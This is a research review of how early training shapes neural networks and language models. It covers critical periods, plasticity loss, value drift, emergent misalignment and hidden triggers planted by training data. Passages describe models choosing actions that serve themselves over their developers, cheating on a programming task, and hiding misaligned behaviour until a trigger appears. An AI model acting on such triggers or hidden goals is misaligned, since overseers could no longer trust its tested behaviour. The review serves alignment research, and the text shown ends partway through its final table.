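*Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether trapped learners would notice a change in their environment. After 64 rounds of the bee game, the researchers changed which combination of features was dangerous, and participants played another 96 rounds. For 21 people, the change affected only bees they were already avoiding. None of them noticed it, and 19 were still using their old rule at the end. Among people who got feedback only on the bees they approached but had learned the correct rule before the change, 69% noticed it.

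In a second experiment, the researchers warned participants that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning greatly helped people who had learned the original rule correctly. Among those whose trap hid the change, 93% still kept a one-feature rule. They had plenty of time to discover the change, but their own choices kept them away from the bees that could have revealed it.

Some people had a one-feature rule that did expose them to the change. Most of them noticed the change and gave up their rule, but few found the correct new one.

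### What breaks a learning trap?

Giving people feedback on every bee is the most reliable way to counter the trap. In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, few people who got this feedback fell into the trap, and more than 60% of them eventually learned the new rule. They could still ignore some features, which suggests that people stay in the trap more because they lack evidence than because they attend poorly.

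Less direct cures have had mixed results. Rich and Gureckis tried making each bee more distinctive, adding randomness to the outcomes and hiding some features, but none of these reduced the trap. Lee and colleagues describe a more successful attempt in which people regularly saw how their earnings compared with the best possible total, so they could tell they were missing something, but not what. *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (2021) found that fewer people fell into the trap when losses were frequent. According to Liu and colleagues, the losses in that version were small and one kind of bee brought a large gain, so people risked little by exploring and could gain a lot.

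Children seem less prone to this kind of trap. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better, although exploring can mean earning fewer rewards. This complicates the idea that early beliefs are especially likely to stick, since young learners may also be the most willing to test them.

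Watching someone else can free people who are already trapped. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues let participants watch 32 choices by another player without seeing the outcomes. Nearly 40% of trapped participants who watched a player using the correct rule later found that rule, as did about 30% of those who watched a player using a different wrong rule. These 30% had not simply copied the other player, since that would have left them with a wrong rule. Seeing someone approach bees they had been avoiding seems to have prompted them to try those bees again. These percentages come from small groups, since only about a third of participants had fallen into the trap.

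The benefit of watching another player depended on that player's rule. In the first of the two experiments, 93% of trapped participants who watched a player with their own rule kept using that rule. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an investor who loses money on a green energy company, avoids the whole sector, and then sees coworkers investing in it profitably. If the coworkers had avoided it too, the investor would have had no such reason to reconsider.

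## Do neural networks give lasting weight to early training?

The trapped learners in the bee game lacked the evidence that would have corrected them. Three experiments published between 2017 and 2022 showed that a neural network can have good evidence and still learn less from it because of its early training. Later work has questioned how permanent the damage is and whether the early data causes it.

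### Blurred images

Cataracts in infancy can permanently weaken a person's sight, even if surgeons later remove them. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether neural networks have a similar weakness. They first trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes using blurred images, each shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged again. They then trained it on clear images for 160 epochs (passes through the training images).

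If the training images stayed blurred beyond about the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear images. Its final error was up to three times as high, although both had trained on clear images for equally long. Blurring the images for 40 epochs did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later. Achille and colleagues call this sensitive period a critical period, after the similar periods that biologists had found in kittens.

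Other disturbances did less harm than blurring. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels had no lasting effect, and replacing the images with random noise did some damage. Noise contains no information about photographs, whereas a network trained on blurred images learns, wrongly, that photographs have no fine detail.

### Warm starts

Early training can do harm even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained models on a random half of a set of photographs and then on the full set, which they call a warm start. They compared these with models trained on the full set from the beginning. The table shows accuracy on new images.

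| Model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer image network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Both kinds of training fitted the training images equally well, so the damage appeared only on new images. Logistic regression was hardly affected, because its training problem has no inferior solutions where training can get stuck. The gap also depended on the task. The large network's accuracy fell from 41.4% to 35.0% on photographs in 100 classes, but barely changed on images of house numbers.

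The two halves came from the same collection, so misleading content cannot explain the gap. Ash and Adams found training settings that closed it, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. The final weights of the successful networks also had little correlation with their starting weights, so these networks did well by largely losing what they learned in the first round.

### An agent and its first hundred experiences

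Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more extreme case in an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. Like many reinforcement learners, the agent stored its past experiences in a replay buffer and trained on them repeatedly. The researchers let it collect 100 experiences, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

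That training setup is impractical, but an agent that made nine updates per step also performed poorly. When the researchers trained a newly initialized network on this agent's stored experiences, it learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. So the data was good enough, but the original network had failed to learn from it. Primacy bias therefore differs from the hot stove effect, in which a learner avoids the experiences it needs.

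A replay buffer favours early experiences because they are available for longer. Suppose an agent stores one experience per step and then trains on one chosen at random. At step t it has a 1/t chance of choosing any particular experience. Adding up these chances shows how often it will have used the experience from step i by step T:

expected uses ≈ ln(T ÷ i)

By step 100,000, the agent has used the experience from step 1,000 about 4.6 times on average, and the experience from step 50,000 about 0.7 times. More updates per step increase both numbers proportionally and raise the risk of overfitting, in which a network learns random features of its data along with the patterns.

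To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of the network to random values but kept the buffer. This raised one algorithm's typical score on 26 Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478, and raised the score of another, which controlled simulated robots from camera images, from 569 to 762. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, because the agent could relearn from its stored experiences. When they also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

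### Why would early training get in the way?

A network's early layers turn raw input into features, such as edges and textures in a photograph, and later layers use these features to produce an answer. If the features learned first work fairly well on new data, training will adjust how the network uses them before building better ones.

Achille and colleagues saw signs of this when they measured how strongly the network's output depended on each layer's connections. Training on blurred images made the output depend more on the highest layers, which handle the overall image, and less on the middle ones. The middle layers regained their importance if the blur ended early, but the balance hardly changed if it ended late.

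Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review other changes that appear in networks that have stopped learning well:

- **Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit contributes nothing, and training gives it no signal to change.
- **Growing weights.** Large weights can make a network's error change sharply with small adjustments, so training becomes unstable.
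- **Collapsing feature rank.** The rank is roughly the number of independent features. When it collapses, different situations look alike to the later layers. An agent with the same features for locked and unlocked chests would have to value a key equally in both cases.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these three changes do not always occur together. Klein and colleagues add that it is unclear whether inactive units cause the problem or are only a symptom.

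### Critical periods in a very simple network

A critical period doesn't require any of these faults. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) produced one in networks that only multiply and add, and so have no units that can switch off.

In one of their models, input reaches the output through two pathways, A and B, like the signals from two eyes. Suppose each pathway has two layers, and let a and b be the amounts they contribute to a feature whose full strength is S. If the weights within each pathway start out equal, training changes a at this rate:

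growth of a = 2 × a × (S − a − b)

The same rule holds for b, with a and b swapped. The term in brackets is the remaining error, which both pathways share, just as the noise and the light share one prediction error in the rule that explains blocking. The extra factor of a means a pathway grows faster if it already contributes more.

Suppose S is 10, and a researcher blocks pathway B until A contributes 9, leaving B at 0.1. Once B is unblocked, both contributions grow by the same percentage until they add up to 10. A finishes at about 9.89 and B at 0.11, whereas each would have contributed 5 if they had started equal and neither had been blocked. B stays small because A has already removed almost all of the error that B could have learned from. With more than two layers, the leading pathway grows by a larger percentage, so its advantage increases. A block late in training has almost no effect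 because there is no error left to drive learning in either pathway.

When Kleinman and colleagues blocked a pathway midway through training, that pathway missed only the features the network had not yet learned. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) similarly argues that each feature has its own critical period while it is forming, which could be well after training starts.

In the pathway model, the network's answers are equally good whichever pathway dominates, so Kleinman and colleagues used a second task to study lasting errors. They gave a network 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers in a table and trained it to fill in the rest, first for a table built from ten underlying patterns and then for one built from five. After a long first stage, networks with two or three layers filled in the second table less accurately than networks that had started fresh. A single-layer network was unaffected, but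 only because it could not fill in the missing numbers well either way.

The damage disappeared when the researchers showed the network 3,000 or 4,000 numbers instead of 2,000. Many different tables fit a small set of numbers, so the network can keep patterns from the first task without making any visible error, but more data rules those patterns out.

### Is the damage permanent?

Achille and colleagues wrote that the effects of blurring a network's early training images cannot be overcome "no matter how much additional training is performed". Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage but found that a simple change to the later training nearly removed it.

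Pawlak used a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, as in one of the original experiments. After 140 epochs of blur, the rate would be about 0.0014, so the network would start on clear images with a rate about 70 times lower than a fresh network's. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch to clear images, the gap almost closed. In a similar test of warm starts, where the network first trained on only 1,000 images, the gap closed completely.

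Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a fixed learning rate. But in their test on these photographs they fixed it at 0.001, so it was low from the start. Their result shows that a critical period does not require a falling learning rate. It does not show whether a high rate would have repaired the damage, though Pawlak's results suggest that it mostly would have.

Ash and Adams also found a way to repair a warm start. Before each new round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number below 1 and added a little random noise. In an experiment where photographs arrived 1,000 at a time, these networks were as accurate as ones trained from scratch and trained much faster.

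Klein and colleagues' survey covers more than 50 methods of preserving plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. It reports that researchers now attribute the loss of plasticity less to early overfitting and more to measurable changes, such as inactive units and growing weights. One reason to doubt the overfitting explanation is that some standard agents lose plasticity on Atari games without training heavily on their early experiences. Klein and colleagues think that heavy reuse of early experiences worsens the loss rather than causing it. They also find that general techniques, such as penalizing large weights, often work better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

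If a network learns poorly later because it overfit its first experiences (primacy bias), the content of those experiences matters, and better early data should help. If networks learn less readily after any long stretch of training (plasticity loss), the first experiences need not be special. Plasticity loss is closer to the θ/age rule, in which learning slows but the earliest years get no extra weight.

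### Plasticity in larger models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and then discarded the copy.

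At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and after the seventh in one with 83 million. The effect was small enough for differences between the training languages to obscure it. The learning-rate schedule restarted with each new language, so a decayed learning rate cannot explain the decline.

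They estimate that the decline begins after T blocks of 5 billion tokens in a model with P parameters:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore makes the decline start about 77% later. By this formula, a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, though the largest model tested had only 314 million parameters. Three small models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed together throughout training, so the loss doesn't require sudden changes of task. None of the internal changes measured, including inactive units and growing weights, explained the decline in every model.

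*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) found that the lasting effect of early training also depends on network size. Harwani and Zheng trained simple image networks first on randomly labelled pictures, then mainly on correctly labelled ones. Narrow networks ended up much less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, but this gap almost vanished in wide networks. The narrow networks reused more of the units that had been most active on the random labels, while the wide networks had other units available.

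Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models predicted English less well than models trained on English in both halves. The comparison is not entirely fair because the models trained on English in both halves saw about twice as much of it, although Harwani and Zheng say each half was largely long enough for learning to level off. The gap shrank when they used English examples for 30% of the updates throughout training.

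Overtraining can also make a model harder to improve with reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on example solutions to maths problems for either 2 or 32 epochs. The model trained for 32 epochs scored slightly higher on a maths test (15.8 compared with 15.2) but then gained much less from reinforcement learning. It gave so much probability to a single choice for each next word that it rarely produced alternatives for reinforcement learning to reward. The researchers restored its ability to improve by moving its weights partway back to the original model's and resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence.

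A network can therefore lose plasticity without its test score showing it. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) makes a similar point but defines plasticity more broadly, as how efficiently an agent turns experience into lasting gains on new tasks. This efficiency varied substantially between models and tasks, and final performance alone did not reveal the differences.

### When does a network forget?

Neural networks are also well known for the opposite problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Plasticity loss concerns how well a network can learn something new, so a network can have both problems.

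Forgetting can happen when two actions share a feature. Suppose an agent values action A as u + s and action B as v + s, where s is the weight on the shared feature and all three weights start at 0. The agent first learns that A brings a reward of 1, which raises u and s to 0.5 each. It then tries only B, which brings no reward. Its estimate for B starts at 0.5 because of the shared feature, and training lowers v and s by 0.25 each to bring that estimate to 0. Its estimate for A has dropped from 1 to 0.75, although it has not tried A again and A's reward has not changed.

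With a separate score for each action, A would have kept its value of 1. Shared features can therefore weaken an old valuation even when the agent avoids the action and the hot stove effect would otherwise preserve that valuation. But sharing doesn't always cause forgetting. If B had brought a reward of 0.5, its estimate would already have been right, and nothing would have changed.

Several conditions affect whether early learning survives:

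- **Error.** Training changes features that produce errors on the new data. It has little reason to change features that still give the right answers, even if better ones exist.
- **Learning rate.** A high rate helps a network move away from its early solution and so makes forgetting more likely. A low rate preserves more of the early solution, including its faults.
- **Capacity.** A large network can use different units for new learning. A small one has to reuse old units, which can both erase the earlier skill and hold back the new one.
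- **Replay.** Continuing to train on old data protects what the network learned from it. If the world has changed, replay also keeps teaching the old lesson, and a reset will not help much while outdated experiences fill the buffer.

Forgetting and a bias towards early learning can occur in the same model. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat pretraining as the early experience of language models that then learn by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning left the features from pretraining almost unchanged, and mostly improved the models on problems that were already fairly easy for them.

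When the researchers trained a model only on hard problems, it gradually solved more of the ones the original model couldn't, but it lost the ability to solve some easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether such training adds new abilities, since a test with many easy problems can hide gains on the hard ones.

### What stays behind?

In most of these experiments, the lasting effect is lower accuracy, a lower score or slower learning. Harwani and Zheng's image networks performed poorly on the random labels they had seen first, whatever their size. The narrow ones had therefore lost what they first learned, but the early training still impaired them. Similarly, the low score of Nikishin and colleagues' damaged agent is evidence that it failed to learn to run well, not that it still valued something from its first 100 experiences.

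Some experiments found more specific traces. When Pawlak blurred only some classes of photograph during early training, the network later misclassified clear images from other classes as members of the blurred classes. Overall accuracy could stay high, which made these errors harder to notice, and restarting the learning rate was less effective against them. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found that speech models kept hidden traces of an early language after they had lost any measurable skill in it. The paper suggests that such traces may also be useful as a basis for later learning.

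These traces are habits of classification and leftover structure, rather than preferences for an outcome. Achille and colleagues also trained a network on scrambled labels, which is closer to changing what an agent should value, because the images stayed the same and only the right answers changed. The network recovered fully from the scrambled labels.

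## Do language models keep what they learned first?

Developers train language models in stages, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour before and after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes straight after pretraining, and preference training often follows. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer labelled, and makes the model more likely to give answers like the better ones.

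### Does preference training change a model's opinions?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models expressed during both stages. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They tested four openly available models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

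Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, instead raised its probability of supporting immigration by 15 points. The models picked up the leanings of their training data. On the topics tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, although both datasets exist mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

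Preference training on two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points, but most changes were much smaller. The main reason seems to be that the two answers in each pair usually expressed the same opinion and differed only in style.

The researchers therefore created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposing opinions. When the preferred answers supported immigration, an algorithm called DPO raised the model's support for it by 53 points. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, the model moved only partway towards that view. Another algorithm, PPO, changed almost nothing, probably because it penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

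The opinions from fine-tuning therefore lasted either because the later data did not contradict them or because the algorithm kept the model close to them. Neither reason depends on the opinions having been learned early. Fine-tuning had replaced the model's earlier answers from pretraining within a small part of one training stage.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar result in commercial models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning. They then compared them with the finished products, which had also gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, and a programming task in which the model could cheat. The researchers caution that this may not apply to other model families. The comparison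 also cannot show whether the later stages failed to change these behaviours or provided little incentive to change them.

### Do models drift back towards their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were close to their pretraining behaviour again. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

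The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues compared models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of another model trained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

They also saved copies of models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers written by later ones. Training error was lower for the later copies trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from substantial (0.159 against 0.202) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is weaker evidence of elasticity, because a less trained model may write text that is easier to predict.

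Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by comparing datasets to springs of different stiffness. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

change in fit to a dataset ∝ 1 ÷ size of the dataset

If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning dataset, a small disturbance affects what the model learned in fine-tuning about 1,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise attributes pretraining's influence to its much larger dataset.

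This explanation doesn't depend on the order of training. The mathematical result treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets combined, so the prediction would be the same if the small dataset had come first. Similarly, if a person weights every year equally, 50 good years outweigh one bad year, whichever came first.

### Does reading about AI have a lasting effect?

Pretraining text includes many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to safety research. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model tends to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. Some models were also trained on computer-generated documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, and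 others on documents in which AI systems behaved badly.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action serves the AI at the expense of what its developers want. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before and after identical post-training. The "late" models saw the extra documents only in a final billion tokens added after the usual pretraining. The post-training figures are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

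| Extra documents about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, late | 1% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour, late | 74% | 43% |

After post-training on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of answers, the models trained on documents about good behaviour still chose the misaligned option 25 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. Before post-training, the documents also reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 40% to 6% on questions based on a textbook for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

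When the documents about bad behaviour appeared throughout pretraining, the model behaved slightly worse at first. After post-training, the effect reversed, and the model behaved better than the one trained without the extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it.

Before post-training, documents added late had more effect than documents spread throughout, although there were only about a tenth as many late documents. This is consistent with a recency effect, but the comparison doesn't isolate one, because the amount and concentration of the documents changed along with their order. The late documents made up half of the text in the final stage, compared with about 1% of the text when they were spread throughout.

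The effect on the models' choices may have lasted simply because later training hardly addressed that behaviour, as in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues. Much of the safety data in post-training dealt with people misusing AI, for instance to get dangerous information, while the scenarios were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training did remove most of the differences between the models on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism. Each version of the model comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

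Two further tests gave mixed evidence on how stable these tendencies are. Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming examples. The models did not return to their behaviour at the end of pretraining, although elasticity predicts that they would. But when the researchers trained the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became misaligned, including those previously trained on text about well-behaved AI.

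### How quickly can later training reverse bad behaviour?

That last result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly more generally. In the best-known case, models trained to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Because the bad behaviour is easy to produce and measure, researchers have used it to study how well later training can undo earlier training.

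*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress the bad behaviour, even when they covered a different subject from the original bad examples. It limits this conclusion to emergent misalignment, since other kinds of bad behaviour might be harder to remove. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that later studies have found several other ways to realign a model quickly.

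In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also tried the opposite sequence. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples realigned the misaligned model, and it then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had protected it.

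But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The apparent immunity had come from the difference in length, which had nothing to do with safety. The result comes mainly from one model and one subject, but it gives good reason to doubt claims that a few good examples can reverse bad training, unless the researchers have matched the two datasets closely.

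Training on good examples can also hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, models could pass the standard tests but still behave badly when a question resembled the insecure-code training, for example when it asked for the answer as Python code.

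The researchers measured this effect in a related experiment that mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them one after the other. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when the instructions looked like a coding task, compared with less than 0.4% without those instructions. A test with ordinary questions could therefore have missed the problem.

The later conversations changed how the models behaved in ordinary situations, but the old behaviour could still appear in situations that resembled the first stage. Later training can therefore change how a model usually behaves without erasing an earlier lesson. This loosely parallels the memory theories of experience effects, in which an old crash influences an investor most when something reminds them of it.

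### Can ordinary fine-tuning undo good behaviour?

Good behaviour can also be fragile. Ji and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written answers. By contrast, the models Tice and colleagues studied kept their behaviour through hundreds of millions of tokens of further training. The type of data probably matters, since Tice and colleagues' test used multiple-choice questions the models had already trained on.

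The length of training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes a model that was misaligned after 40 steps of training on insecure code. Stopping after 8 steps preserved its performance on the coding task and avoided the misalignment. The model had therefore learned the skill before its behaviour changed more widely, so fine-tuning can preserve a model's earlier good behaviour if the developer stops in time.

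### When clean data makes a bad lesson stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding good data can strengthen the effect of bad data. They told a model to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German.

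With 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users added to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned another name. Longer training does not explain the result, because training for just as long on the original 5,000 lists still produced no German.

The researchers found the same pattern in several other settings:

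- **Old bird names.** They trained a model to give Michael bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. After they added modern bird names for other users, the share of its answers to Michael that sounded nineteenth-century rose from 8.1% to 71.9%.
- **Cheating on tasks.** They trained a model on examples of gaming a test, together with an instruction that allowed it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7% when 80% of the examples were honest answers without the instruction.
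- **Handwritten digits.** They labelled some digits as 7 and put a white patch in the corner of each. A small image classifier then mistook 9.8% of other patched digits for a 7. After they added correctly labelled digits without the patch, it mistook 60.5% of them.

The explanation resembles blocking, in which learning about one cue reduces learning about another. In the bad data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the model cannot learn from that data which one goes with speaking German. It mostly connects German with the task, which does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean data contains the task without any hidden German, so the model connects German with the name instead.

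Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

strength of the hidden behaviour = 1 ÷ (1 + c ÷ P + c ÷ (a + q × C))

P is the number of bad examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c, set here to 50 and 1,500, represent how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 bad examples and no clean ones, the strength is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1) raises it to about 76%. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they don't test the formula because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

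The effect occurs only when the bad examples contain a trigger that the clean ones lack and the clean examples resemble the bad ones. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. There must also be enough bad examples, about 500 in the main experiment. The language models were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and some earlier studies found that clean data does weaken the influence of bad data.

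Clarke and colleagues' experiments show that the effect of one set of examples can depend on the rest of the training data. A developer who finds that some early data had no visible effect therefore cannot assume that it will stay harmless as training continues. Clarke and colleagues mixed the bad and clean data together, so their experiments do not test whether early training has more influence than late training.

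### Do these studies measure values or actions?

Most of this evidence is about what models say. Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions in written answers. Rao, Dubiński and Clarke and their colleagues mainly used open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model judge the answers or classify their language. Ji and colleagues scored how positive or safe the models' writing was.

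Tice and colleagues asked models to choose between actions, but only by answering multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind's programming task comes closest to measuring behaviour, because the model had to make a program run faster and could do so honestly or cheat. A model might keep expressing an opinion from early training without acting on it, or keep acting on an old habit it never mentions, so studies of stated values cannot settle whether early training fixes what a model pursues.

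### Is it the order of training or the amount?

Pretraining comes first and is far larger than anything that follows. The models in the study by Tice and colleagues were trained on about 550 billion tokens before supervised fine-tuning and about 4 billion during it. Something learned in pretraining may therefore last because the model had so much training on it, rather than because it came first. As with the maze agents, a test of primacy needs equal training on each kind of data.

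In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) ran a test close to this. People usually find a second language harder to learn after childhood, but adults who move abroad rarely forget their first. The researchers asked whether two small language models, with 125 and 137 million parameters, would show the same pattern. They trained the models on 600 million tokens of one language, repeated six times, and then on the same amount of another. For comparison, they trained other models on the same amount of each language, but alternated between the two from the start.

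The models behaved unlike people in both respects. Those that started English late, after German or Finnish, learned it at least as well as those that alternated between the two languages from the start. They also forgot their first language almost completely once training on it stopped, even when the researchers repeated each language's training data 48 times instead of six. Including the first language in the second stage prevented this catastrophic forgetting.

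The researchers could produce a more human pattern only by penalizing changes to the connections that mattered most to the first language. The models then kept some of that language but learned the second one poorly, and longer training did not help. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO's penalty similarly preserved the opinions from fine-tuning. In both cases, early learning lasted because the researchers used training methods that protected it.

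This is good evidence that early training does not have a lasting advantage in language models just because it came first. But it concerns skill in a language, and the models were tiny by current standards. Larger models might keep more of their first language because they have more capacity to store both languages.

The closest equivalent for values is an experiment by Rao and colleagues, who trained a model on paired examples of risky and safe advice, in both orders. When the answers were similar in length, the most recent training stage largely determined how the model behaved. But the model had already been through its developer's safety training, so neither order started from a neutral point.

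*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained on the same texts in random order with models pretrained on them sorted by three measures of linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning. Order affected training stability in the smaller models, but the differences narrowed in larger ones. Sorting by difficulty also grouped texts from similar sources, so the study could not fully separate the effects of difficulty and subject matter.

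Even careful studies of training order can accidentally change how much of each kind of data a model trains on. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) trained models on artificial languages in six stages, from three-word sentences to eight-word ones. These models trained on the same total number of sentences as the comparison models. But to prevent forgetting, each stage also drew 5% of its sentences from each earlier length. If the stages were equal in size, the models trained on the shortest sentences about 1.7 times as often as the longest ones.

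*The Order Is The Message* cites earlier work in which a better order of training data alone sped up learning on images and text. But these studies measure learning speed, stability and grammar, and none tests whether values learned earlier last longer. Developers also usually shuffle the data within each training stage, so no stage has a distinct early period comparable to a person's childhood.

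## Could a trained agent keep valuing a means after its reason has gone?

Networks can keep traces of early training, but the experiments so far mostly measured accuracy, skills and stated opinions. The hypothesis of fixed instrumental valuations concerns what an agent pursues:

1. Early in training, a means such as a key leads to reward, and the agent learns to value it.
2. Later, the means stops leading to reward, and pursuing it has a cost.
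3. Training continues, and the agent's experience includes evidence of the change.
4. The agent still pursues the means more than a similar agent that never learned to value it.

Picking up useless keys must carry a penalty, because otherwise training gives the agent no reason to stop. The comparison is also needed, since any agent will run into some keys by accident.

### Four explanations for the same behaviour

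An agent may keep fetching useless keys for at least four reasons. Its stored estimate of the value of fetching keys may not yet reflect that they are useless. It may have a habit, so that seeing a key triggers fetching regardless of what follows. It may mistakenly believe that chests still need keys and plan its route accordingly. Or it may have come to value keys for their own sake. Three tests can distinguish these explanations.

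| Explanation | The agent watches a chest open without a key | The keys move to a place it can reach only by a new route | The agent makes many costly trips for useless keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale value estimate | Keeps fetching keys | Does not work out the route | Gradually stops |
| Habit | Keeps fetching keys | Does not work out the route | Keeps going |
| Mistaken belief | Stops | Works out the route | Stops after opening a chest without a key |
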